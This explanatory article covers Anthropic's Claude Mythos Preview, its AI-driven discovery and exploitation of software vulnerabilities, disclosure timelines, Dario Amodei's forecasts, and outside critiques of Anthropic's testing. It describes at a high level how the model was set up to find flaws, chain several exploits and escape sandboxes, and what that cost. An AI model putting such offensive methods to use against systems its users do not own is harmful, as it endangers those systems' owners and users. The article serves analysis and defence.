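# Dario Amodei's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos, zero-day vulnerabilities and AI cyber risk

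## Zero-day vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. When the company announced it on 7 April 2026, it declined to release the model to the public because it could find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, often with no human help after the first instruction. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times in a lunch interview that AI was both valuable and dangerous and that he expected other developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Judging that warning requires some knowledge of how people find and repair software flaws, and of the terms they use.

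### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to crash it, take control of it or steal data. Most start as ordinary programming mistakes, as one did in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account by Anthropic's security testers, traces the mistake to 2003, when it was harmless. In 2010 a rewrite of the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability that let a specially built video crash the program. Automated testing tools ran the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April. Mythos Preview found the vulnerability after sixteen years, Anthropic reported it to FFmpeg's maintainers (the people who look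 after the code), and they issued a patch, an update that removes a vulnerability.

A patch protects a machine only once it is installed there. Everyone who builds FFmpeg into another product has to adopt the new version and release an update, which users then have to install. Installation can take months, and on neglected machines it never happens.

A software flaw is a zero-day vulnerability as long as the developers do not know about it, and so have not written a fix. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an N-day vulnerability, where N is the number of days since it became public, and it remains one while any machines still lack the patch. A flaw that someone has reported privately but nobody has yet fixed is strictly neither, though security people usually still call it a zero-day.

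Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days, flaws for which a patch already exists, are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, and that they account for a large share of real-world harm. An attacker can compare the old code with the patched code, see what the developers changed, and use the weakness against anyone who has not yet updated. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, calls the time between a fix coming out and a user installing it the "patch gap". Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote for that team in November that AI had so shortened the time attackers need that defenders might reasonably assume no delay between patch and attack. This complicates any plan to improve security by finding flaws in bulk, because each zero-day that a defender finds and fixes becomes an N-day on the machines of people who are slow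 to update.

### From flaw to exploit

Carlini and colleagues call a vulnerability "only a potential weakness". To do damage, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to carry out an attack. The research group Epoch AI treats finding vulnerabilities and designing exploits as separate abilities, and points out that an attack needs both.

A vulnerability can be a long way from a working exploit. Modern systems have several defences, and a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, so attackers may have to combine several flaws to control a machine. Some flaws are of little use to attackers. Anthropic's testers thought the sixteen-year-old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, and did not rate it as critical, the highest level on the usual severity scale (low, medium, high, critical).

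When Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", it was counting possible starting points for attacks. The number of working attacks was smaller, but the company was worried about the model's ability to produce them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost always failed to exploit them unaided. Mythos Preview alarmed the testers because it could turn a flaw into an exploit and then join several exploits into a complete attack.

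### The 90-day convention

When someone finds a flaw in another organisation's software, publishing it immediately lets attackers exploit it before a fix exists, but never publishing it lets the developers put off the repair indefinitely, and some will. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a set deadline. Tech Brew explained after the Mythos findings that the customary deadline is 90 days. The deadline has constrained large companies, and Google's strictness about it led to a quarrel with Microsoft in 2015.

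Most versions of the rule add a second wait after the patch, so that users can install it before the technical details come out. From 2021 to November 2026, Project Zero used a "90 + 30" rule, which gave developers 90 days to produce a fix and users 30 more to receive it. Trail of Bits, a private security firm, follows the same rule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic's second wait is longer, at about 45 days. Its policy also allows 14 extra days for a developer who is close to a fix, and sets a target of seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

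Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, complained that the policy in force that spring contradicted itself. In one place Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first, but in another it would wait 45 days after the patch. The first sentence probably covers the existence of the flaw, and the second the full technical account. Carlini and colleagues give the outer limit as 90 plus 45 days from the report. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the announcement, 7 April, the deadline was therefore 6 July for the fix and 20 August for the technical details.

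Even this understates the delay, because the count starts when a flaw is reported, not when it is discovered. In April, Anthropic was having human experts validate every report before sending it, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms. The checking was slow, and flaws still waiting for it had no deadline.

As a result, outsiders could examine almost nothing in April 2026. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic described a handful and asked readers to take the rest on trust, conceding that this made some of its claims hard to verify. As a partial substitute, it printed cryptographic hashes for a number of unpublished flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a document but that reveals nothing of its contents. When Anthropic eventually publishes a document, anyone can recompute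 its hash and confirm that the company held that exact text in April. The hash does not show whether the document is any good, and Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the files could, for all a hash proves, be empty.

Anthropic then fell behind schedule in publishing details of the vulnerabilities. Some weeks after it opened a public ledger of its findings, Garrity counted ten that had passed the 90-day mark without details appearing, with another 168 due to pass it within a month. The company was still behind in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline unpublished, and gives their maintainers a further 30 days. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of 629 that had been patched, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic,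 2026). It had sent 3,225 of those reports straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The dashboard counts a vulnerability as patched once maintainers release a fix, and does not measure how many users have installed it.

Both Google and Anthropic have since concluded that 90 days is too long. The convention rested on the assumption that a flaw found by one researcher was unlikely to be found by anyone else for months, which no longer holds when many people can point similar models at the same code. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days on 13 November 2026 and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich reports that software makers had argued against moving faster, since publishing flaws they could not yet fix would expose their users. Anthropic is moving faster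 anyway, and from 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. It will also shorten the wait after a patch from 45 days to 30. These changes are not retroactive, so under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, everything it reported in 2026 stays on the old 90-day deadline.

### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

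Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Amodei, its chief executive, earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and worked at Google Brain, then became vice-president of research at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Like its predecessors, it learned from web text, other datasets and material generated by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes large gains in software engineering, reasoning, office work and research assistance as well as in security. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking whether it was likely to damage the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a check on any model.

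Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train" Claude Mythos for its cyber abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the capacity to work unsupervised. This is plausible, since finding a vulnerability largely means reading code closely and noticing where it behaves differently from what its author intended. But the claim is hard to check from outside because the training data are proprietary, and the code could have included a good deal of security material even if Anthropic did not "explicitly" train the model for cyber abilities.

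If models that get better at programming also get better at attacking software, then every company trying to build a better programming assistant is on the way to something like Mythos, whether it intends to be or not. Others could then catch up soon, as Amodei expected, without leaks or theft. It would also be difficult to remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the same improvements make the model better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

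### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing opened on 7 April with eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and could use the model on open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic expected them to search their programs for flaws and stage trial break-ins on their own systems. The terms of access limited them to cybersecurity work.

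Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. This split is a little odd for a scheme meant to get flaws fixed. Credits pay for finding flaws and can help with drafting fixes, but somebody still has to review each report and ship the patch, and in open-source projects that work often falls to a few overstretched maintainers.

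Anthropic started the project because it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less careful about safety, and wanted the most important software repaired first. Carlini and colleagues believe that such models will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use them to remove flaws before new code ships. They are less confident about the short run, when attackers might have the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly.

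Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, did not require this decision. Anthropic hoped eventually to sell "Mythos-class models" to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its vetting.

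Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what the project had learned. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. This rule and the wait for patches both limited the public evidence. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had relaxed the rule to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements.

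Some observers had seen a similar launch in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications". Amodei was then a research director at OpenAI and led the work on GPT-2. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November that year. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

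The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* draws the parallel and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both launches, but allows that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The suspicion is fair, since an alarming announcement about a product also publicizes it. But OpenAI feared what people might do with convincing text, which was hard to test in advance. Anthropic made claims about flaws in specific programs, and the maintainers of those programs could check them.

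## What Amodei told the Financial Times

A week or so after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei had lunch at an Italian restaurant in San Francisco with John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the Financial Times. The interview, part of the newspaper's "Lunch with the FT" series, was public by 17 April 2026. Besides hacking, Amodei talked about job losses, what billionaires like himself owe society, and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which had inspired him to work in AI.

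### The cyber warning

The interview appeared alongside a claim that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Lapshin and Kotova, who summarised the conversation for the news site Oninvest, attribute this claim to Anthropic, not Amodei. They also overstate it by saying the flaws were in all existing operating systems and browsers. *Right problem, wrong solution* (Browne, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the thousands included "some in every major operating system and web browser". That would be true even if each had only a few, and it doesn't cover minor systems.

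Even a correct count of vulnerabilities would not prove the model's skill at writing exploits. Christina Criddle, the newspaper's AI correspondent, called that skill the significant change in a May podcast episode about Anthropic (Financial Times, *AI Labs*, 2026).

Amodei "suspects" that open-source models and Chinese developers will "be able to replicate Mythos's capabilities within ...", though the wording seems to be Thornhill's. Counted from the interview, that period runs from mid-October 2026 to mid-April 2027.

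The forecast covers two different events. A Chinese company could match Mythos and keep its model private, as Anthropic did, or a developer could release an equally capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone could download and run. The developer could not take back those abilities after release. The forecast also does not define what counts as replicating Mythos. A rival might equal it at finding flaws but still be well behind at exploiting them.

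Some analysts thought Mythos had given Anthropic the capabilities of a state, and Thornhill recalled on the podcast that he had also asked Amodei whether such companies should be nationalised. Amodei replied that it would be too dangerous for any one company or government to control the technology alone. He presented Project Glasswing as a way of sharing it and hoped it might become a model for future governance, although Anthropic alone had chosen the participants.

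Amodei wanted governments to treat AI "the way you regulate cars and aeroplanes". Everyone accepts that these machines have "enormous economic value", he said, but "If they aren't built right, they can kill you." The description of AI as valuable and dangerous summarises this passage, where he was talking about AI in general, not Mythos. According to Lapshin and Kotova, he proposed mandatory testing to standards set by a third party, and suggested the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by AI companies. The standards would be like basic checks that a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts.

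### If scaling continues

Amodei also told Thornhill that AI progress showed no sign of slowing down. "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow," he said, in the version that appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. He was talking about scaling, the practice of making models more capable by training them with more computing power. He calls the idea the "big blob of compute". (In Lapshin and Kotova's machine-translated English the blob became a coma, which is a good reason not to quote them word for word.)

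This matters for the cyber warning because Anthropic says Mythos's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements. If more computing power keeps producing such improvements, and hacking skill keeps coming with them, the next models will be better than Mythos at attacking software. By the time others match Mythos, Anthropic will have something stronger. Defenders who have fixed everything Mythos could find will have to start again with its successor, and any head start they get will have to be repeated with each generation of models.

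Either premise could fail. Amodei is hardly a neutral forecaster, since his company raises money on the expectation that scaling will continue. But *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published in June, notes that the scaling laws, which predict how general ability grows with computing power, have more than a decade of evidence behind them.

The link between general ability and hacking skill is less certain. In Bloomberg's June 2026 documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei described Mythos's improvement at finding vulnerabilities as a particularly large jump and said it had surprised him. Such jumps are hard to predict from a smooth trend. A rival with good general scores might be one version away from matching Mythos, or several, so the six-to-twelve-month forecast could be too short or too long.

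### On stage with Jamie Dimon

On 5 May, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase, one of Glasswing's launch partners. The host asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. Neither man answered yes or no, as Lichtenberg reported in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (2026), but Amodei called the risks "very real" and gave several figures that accounts of the lunch had not included.

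He said a previous model had found roughly 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser three months earlier, while Mythos had found almost 300 there and "thousands, probably by now tens of thousands, beyond closed doors". Anthropic had not announced many of these because "only a small fraction have been fixed".

"Tens of thousands" was a big increase on the "thousands" of four weeks before, and no outsider could check it. By November, Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws. Both numbers could be right if most of the remaining flaws were in partners' private code or still waiting for a human check, but the public record supports only the claim of "thousands".

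Amodei also guessed that other AI labs were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". He based a deadline on the Chinese figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying "we have roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities".

This deadline leaves out the nearer rivals. If other labs were one to three months behind, some of them would have a model like Mythos by early August. Defenders would then have until November or later only if those labs restricted access too. Lichtenberg pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already released, had done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack.

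Counting from 5 May also starts too late, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. A developer six to twelve months behind Anthropic and moving at the same speed would reach that version between late August 2026 and late February 2027, ten weeks sooner than a count from 5 May suggests.

Amodei was more hopeful about companies that used the time well. He said they could end up "in a better position than we started in", because "there's only so many bugs to find" and programmers could use models like Mythos to write more secure code from the start. Dimon said companies used to have a week or two to apply a patch, but now needed to do it in minutes.

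Any fixed piece of code contains a finite number of bugs, but how many anyone can find depends on who is looking, as Amodei's Firefox figures show. The earlier model found 20, which might have seemed like nearly all of them, and then Mythos found almost 300. If scaling has no end in sight, a later model may find even more, and developers keep adding new code in the meantime.

In the Bloomberg documentary, Amodei instead described the future as a game of cat and mouse. Attackers would eventually get models like Mythos, and by then defenders would need even better ones. If the supply of bugs is finite, the work can be finished, or nearly so, but this contest would continue as long as both sides kept getting better tools. His description in the documentary fits better with what he told Thornhill about scaling.

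### From June to September

His position on regulation hardened over the two months after the lunch. On 5 May he still favoured the car industry as a model for regulation. When asked about a possible executive order creating an approval process like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he replied that the FDA "slows down medical progress a lot".

Amodei's June essay goes further. He compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and uses the US Federal Aviation Administration as his template. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Axios covered the essay on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

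At lunch Amodei had suggested that an industry-backed body might set the standards, but by June he wanted the state to have a veto. He still did not favour the FDA as a model, and he criticises its slowness again in the essay, but the FDA can also keep a product off the market. His proposal was therefore closer to the one he had rejected in May than his remarks on stage implied.

Amodei also draws broader conclusions from Mythos in the essay than he did in April, when he used it as a reason to regulate AI. He writes that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of strategic consequence, and he treats it as the first in a series of dangers. He thinks biological risks may soon follow and that "serious AI autonomy risks", meaning harm from systems that act outside human control, may not be far behind. He adds in a footnote that severe biological risks could be harder to manage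 because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders.

His view on who should control the technology hardly changed. Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a longer cut of the Bloomberg interview from 17 June, shows him calling for checks and balances on both companies and government. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that in September he was still uneasy about private control, but still preferred joint governance to leaving it all to the state.

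On 5 May, Amodei spoke of "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities. In the longer Bloomberg interview, released later, he spoke of 271 new ones in Firefox and "thousands" inside private companies. Bloomberg may have recorded the interview well before releasing it, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean he backed away from the earlier figure.

The biggest change was in what Amodei concluded from the speed of progress. In April, he said "We don't see anything slowing down" as part of an optimistic case for how far AI could go. By September, he still saw the same trend but called exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. In another interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he complained that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

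### Principles and commercial interests

Thornhill reported that Amodei's tone annoys many people in Silicon Valley, "who note how his principles align with Anthropic's commercial interests". One critic accused him of "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool", though a veteran investor called him "the real genuine article". When Thornhill raised the marketing accusation at lunch, Amodei laughed. Thornhill later said on the Financial Times podcast that stirring up fear seemed a peculiar way to sell a product.

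It is less peculiar when the customers are large institutions worried about their security. Anthropic was heading for a stock-market flotation when the interview appeared. Anthropic's *The Briefing* describes the company's event with Dimon as being for executives at the world's largest financial institutions. Anthropic also used the event to launch ready-made AI agents for banks and a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to another report from the day, Lichtenberg's *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (2026). That same morning, the audience heard that banks had six to twelve months to repair their software.

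The criticism returned in July in a different form. After the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, dozens of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a joint letter asking the American government not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Critics accused it of protecting its business of selling access to closed models, and Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The suspicion is understandable, because a capable model that anyone can download is both the security problem Amodei had described in April and a cheap competitor to Claude, so any restriction would help Anthropic on both counts.

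Amodei's best answer, which he gave to Bloomberg, is that keeping Mythos off the market has cost Anthropic a lot of money. The amount is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the model would have earned, but the company's revenue still more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Its servers were also reportedly strained, so it might have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone anyway, though Amodei denies that it had bought too little computing power. Anthropic also used Mythos internally, which Amodei says greatly sped up its research.

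Amodei's warning could be true even if Anthropic profits from it, so it is better to check what he said against evidence that does not depend on his motives.

### The claims that evidence can test

Some of his statements are judgements that no test will settle, such as the danger of sole control or the likeness between AI and aeroplanes. The same goes for the 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse that he gave Bloomberg. Others, including Anthropic's claims about the model on which his warning relies, can turn out to be right or wrong:

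1. **Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.** The people who maintain the software can confirm or reject each report.
2. **Mythos can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, which earlier models rarely managed.** Outsiders with access can give it and other models the same tasks.
3. **Other leading labs were one to three months behind in early May.** If so, at least one should have matched Mythos by early August 2026.
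4. **Open-weight models and Chinese developers will match Mythos within six to twelve months of the interview.** That means between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027, on tests of exploitation as well as of finding flaws.
5. **Defenders have enough time to fix the flaws first.** The evidence here is the number of patches that developers release and users install, set against the attacks that investigators record.
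6. **The supply of bugs will run low.** Successive models should then find fewer new flaws in the same code.
7. **Progress is not slowing down.** Later models should beat Mythos on the same cyber tests.

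## Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, almost everything the public knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from tests that Anthropic had run over the previous few weeks. The tests bear on the claims that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that it could turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic also designed the tests and chose which results to publish. The numbers are still worth considering, but some of them measure something narrower than a quick reading suggests.

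### Why the testers went after unknown flaws

Developers usually measure a model's hacking skill using problems with known answers, and by April the existing sets had become too easy. Both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 got perfect scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained hacking exercises with a checkable answer), according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 67%.

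Another weakness of problems with known answers is that a model may be reproducing a solution from its training data, which includes bug reports, patches and detailed accounts of old attacks from the public web. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities. In a few cases, it referred to published walkthroughs.

Testing with zero-days avoids this problem, because the model can't have read about a flaw that nobody knew existed. It may still have read about a similar mistake in another program, but human experts rely on that kind of knowledge too. The search is also useful in itself, since developers can fix what the model finds. However, the results can't be scored, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains or what share of them the model missed.

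Testers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. They asked the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. To keep copies of the model from finding the same bug, they gave each one a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy of Mythos Preview then checked each report and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

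The testers concentrated on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Programmers write most critical software in languages that allow such mistakes, and an automatic tool can confirm them with near certainty, which makes false alarms unlikely. The team had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were genuine. However, the tests provide much less evidence about flaws that no tool can confirm as reliably, such as a login system that lets in the wrong person.

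### Two old flaws and what they cost

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many organisations run it on their firewalls. Mythos Preview found a memory error that had been in OpenBSD's networking code for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the error to crash it repeatedly, which might bring down a company's network. The flaw did not let an attacker steal data or take control. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical vulnerability the model found in OpenBSD, which implies that in a thousand runs the model found no way to take over an OpenBSD machine remotely.

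Those thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 each on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, that figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so anyone hoping to find the flaw would have had to pay for the failures too.

Even $20,000 is a rough guide to what a repeat would cost. Suppose each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. A new batch of a thousand runs would then miss it about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), and the searcher would have to pay for another batch. But the original runs also produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were 40, each cost less than $500 on average. These figures exclude the wages of the people who built the set-up and checked the results, but they are still low by the standards of professional security work.

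The FFmpeg search was similar, with several hundred runs costing roughly $10,000. It found the sixteen-year-old flaw, which Anthropic did not rate as critical, and several others, three of which the maintainers fixed in version 8.1. Automated testing tools had missed the old flaw because they feed a program huge numbers of random files, and only a very unusual file triggers it. A reader of the code can notice the mistake without having such a file.

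Both cases are good evidence that the model can find flaws that people and tools have missed. Neither flaw gives an attacker control of anything, though, so the cases are poor evidence of danger.

### How Anthropic arrived at "thousands"

By the time of the April announcement, Anthropic's security contractors had reviewed only 198 of the many vulnerability reports that Mythos Preview had written and rated for severity. They gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of these, and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that, if the remaining reports were equally reliable, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

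The arithmetic is sound, but the 198 reports were not a random sample. If they had been, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, and either end of that range would still support "thousands". Anthropic sent the reports with the highest severity to its contractors first, and a model could well be more reliable about a glaring flaw than about a borderline one. The contractors were also working for Anthropic, and the model's rating may have swayed them if they saw it before choosing their own.

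A maintainer who has to fix the code is a better judge, and Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox later provided a much more rigorous test. The estimate was reasonable in April, but Anthropic's announcement presented it as a count.

### Fifteen hashes

Anthropic published fifteen cryptographic hashes for the unpatched flaws and exploits mentioned in its April account. They cover two attacks on web browsers, three ways for an ordinary user to take over an operating system, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and a remote crash of an operating system. The rest concern cryptography libraries, the Linux kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates cloud customers who share a computer.

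The hashes prevent the company from claiming it made a discovery earlier than it did. They don't prove that the model wrote the files without help or that the exploits in them work. Once a file is public, outsiders can test the exploit on an old version of the software to see whether it works. Even then, they will have checked only about a dozen of the thousands of findings.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the disclosure period ended. In July its page still listed all fifteen hashes, but the deadline for anything reported on the day of the announcement was not until 20 August.

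Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five attacks. They target Chrome, Safari and an Android lock screen, crash Windows remotely, and take over Linux without any action from the user. Several match categories on the April list, but they are probably different flaws, because Anthropic attributes them to an unreleased research model that it had used "over the past few months". Only a file that matches one of the hashes would prove that Anthropic has published one of the missing documents.

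### From a flaw to a working attack

Anthropic's main evidence about exploits comes from a test using flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla had patched them in the next version. Anthropic gave models the crashes caused by these flaws and asked them to build working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it got partway, gaining some control over the processor.

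Anthropic later described the test as five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, or 250 in all. The April figures fit this total. They add up to 210 (181 plus 29), which is 84% of 250, and *Firefox 147*, another page of the online summary, gives the same overall success rate. Mythos Preview therefore built a full exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, or about 72%.

The exploits counted here worked on a test version of the engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In a real browser, an attacker with one of these exploits would need at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox.

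Most of Mythos Preview's 181 successes used the same two bugs, which were much easier to exploit than the others. The model was free to choose which bug to develop. When Anthropic removed those two, it still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, or 11 in 250. Opus 4.6 had access to the same two bugs and almost always failed, so the improvement is real, but comparing 181 successes with Opus 4.6's two exaggerates how many different flaws the new model could exploit.

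The other April comparison used software with no known flaws to start from. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in outside data, across about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, one at tier 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all ten in fully patched software.

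At the bottom of the scale, Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as its predecessors. At the top, it was the only model to succeed, with ten successes in 7,000 runs, or one in 700. That low rate is little comfort to defenders, since an attacker who can afford 7,000 runs may need only one success.

Carlini and colleagues also describe individual attacks:

- **FreeBSD.** Mythos Preview found and exploited, without help, a flaw that gives a stranger on the network complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service.
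- **A web browser.** The model combined four vulnerabilities to get past the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. This is the step missing from the Firefox test, though Anthropic did not name the browser.
- **Linux.** Starting from flaws that were already public, it built an attack that gives an ordinary user full control. The more difficult of two examples took under a day and cost under $2,000.
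- **A virtual machine monitor.** It found a flaw but failed to produce a working exploit.

Anthropic also says that engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. If this happens often, it may matter more than anything else in the April account, because it would mean attackers no longer need expertise. But it is an anecdote, and Anthropic does not say how often such attempts failed.

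### AISLE's objection

Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, a security company with its own AI bug-hunting system, argued that much of this did not require Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models the company tried spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, but one small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and proposed roughly the right fix.

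The obvious reply is that AISLE had already done the difficult part. An operating system contains a vast amount of code, but AISLE showed each model only the flawed function, explained what it did, and asked about security problems. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the experiment did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws in a large codebase without this help. Fort agrees that the tests were narrower than that.

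A reader of AISLE's post then found a more damaging problem. He gave one of the small models the patched version of the FreeBSD code, and it reported a vulnerability anyway. AISLE repeated the check with six models, three times each, and published the results:

| Model | Spotted the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the patched code as safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
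| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models reported the flaw every time it was there, but also in 12 of the 18 runs where it was absent. A model that behaved like this everywhere would be almost useless on its own. In a program with a thousand functions and one real flaw, it would raise about 666 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, because a freshly patched function looks more like a vulnerable one than most code does. But maintainers already struggle with bad reports, and the fact that all eight models found the flaw is much less impressive given that most of them would have said the same about safe code.

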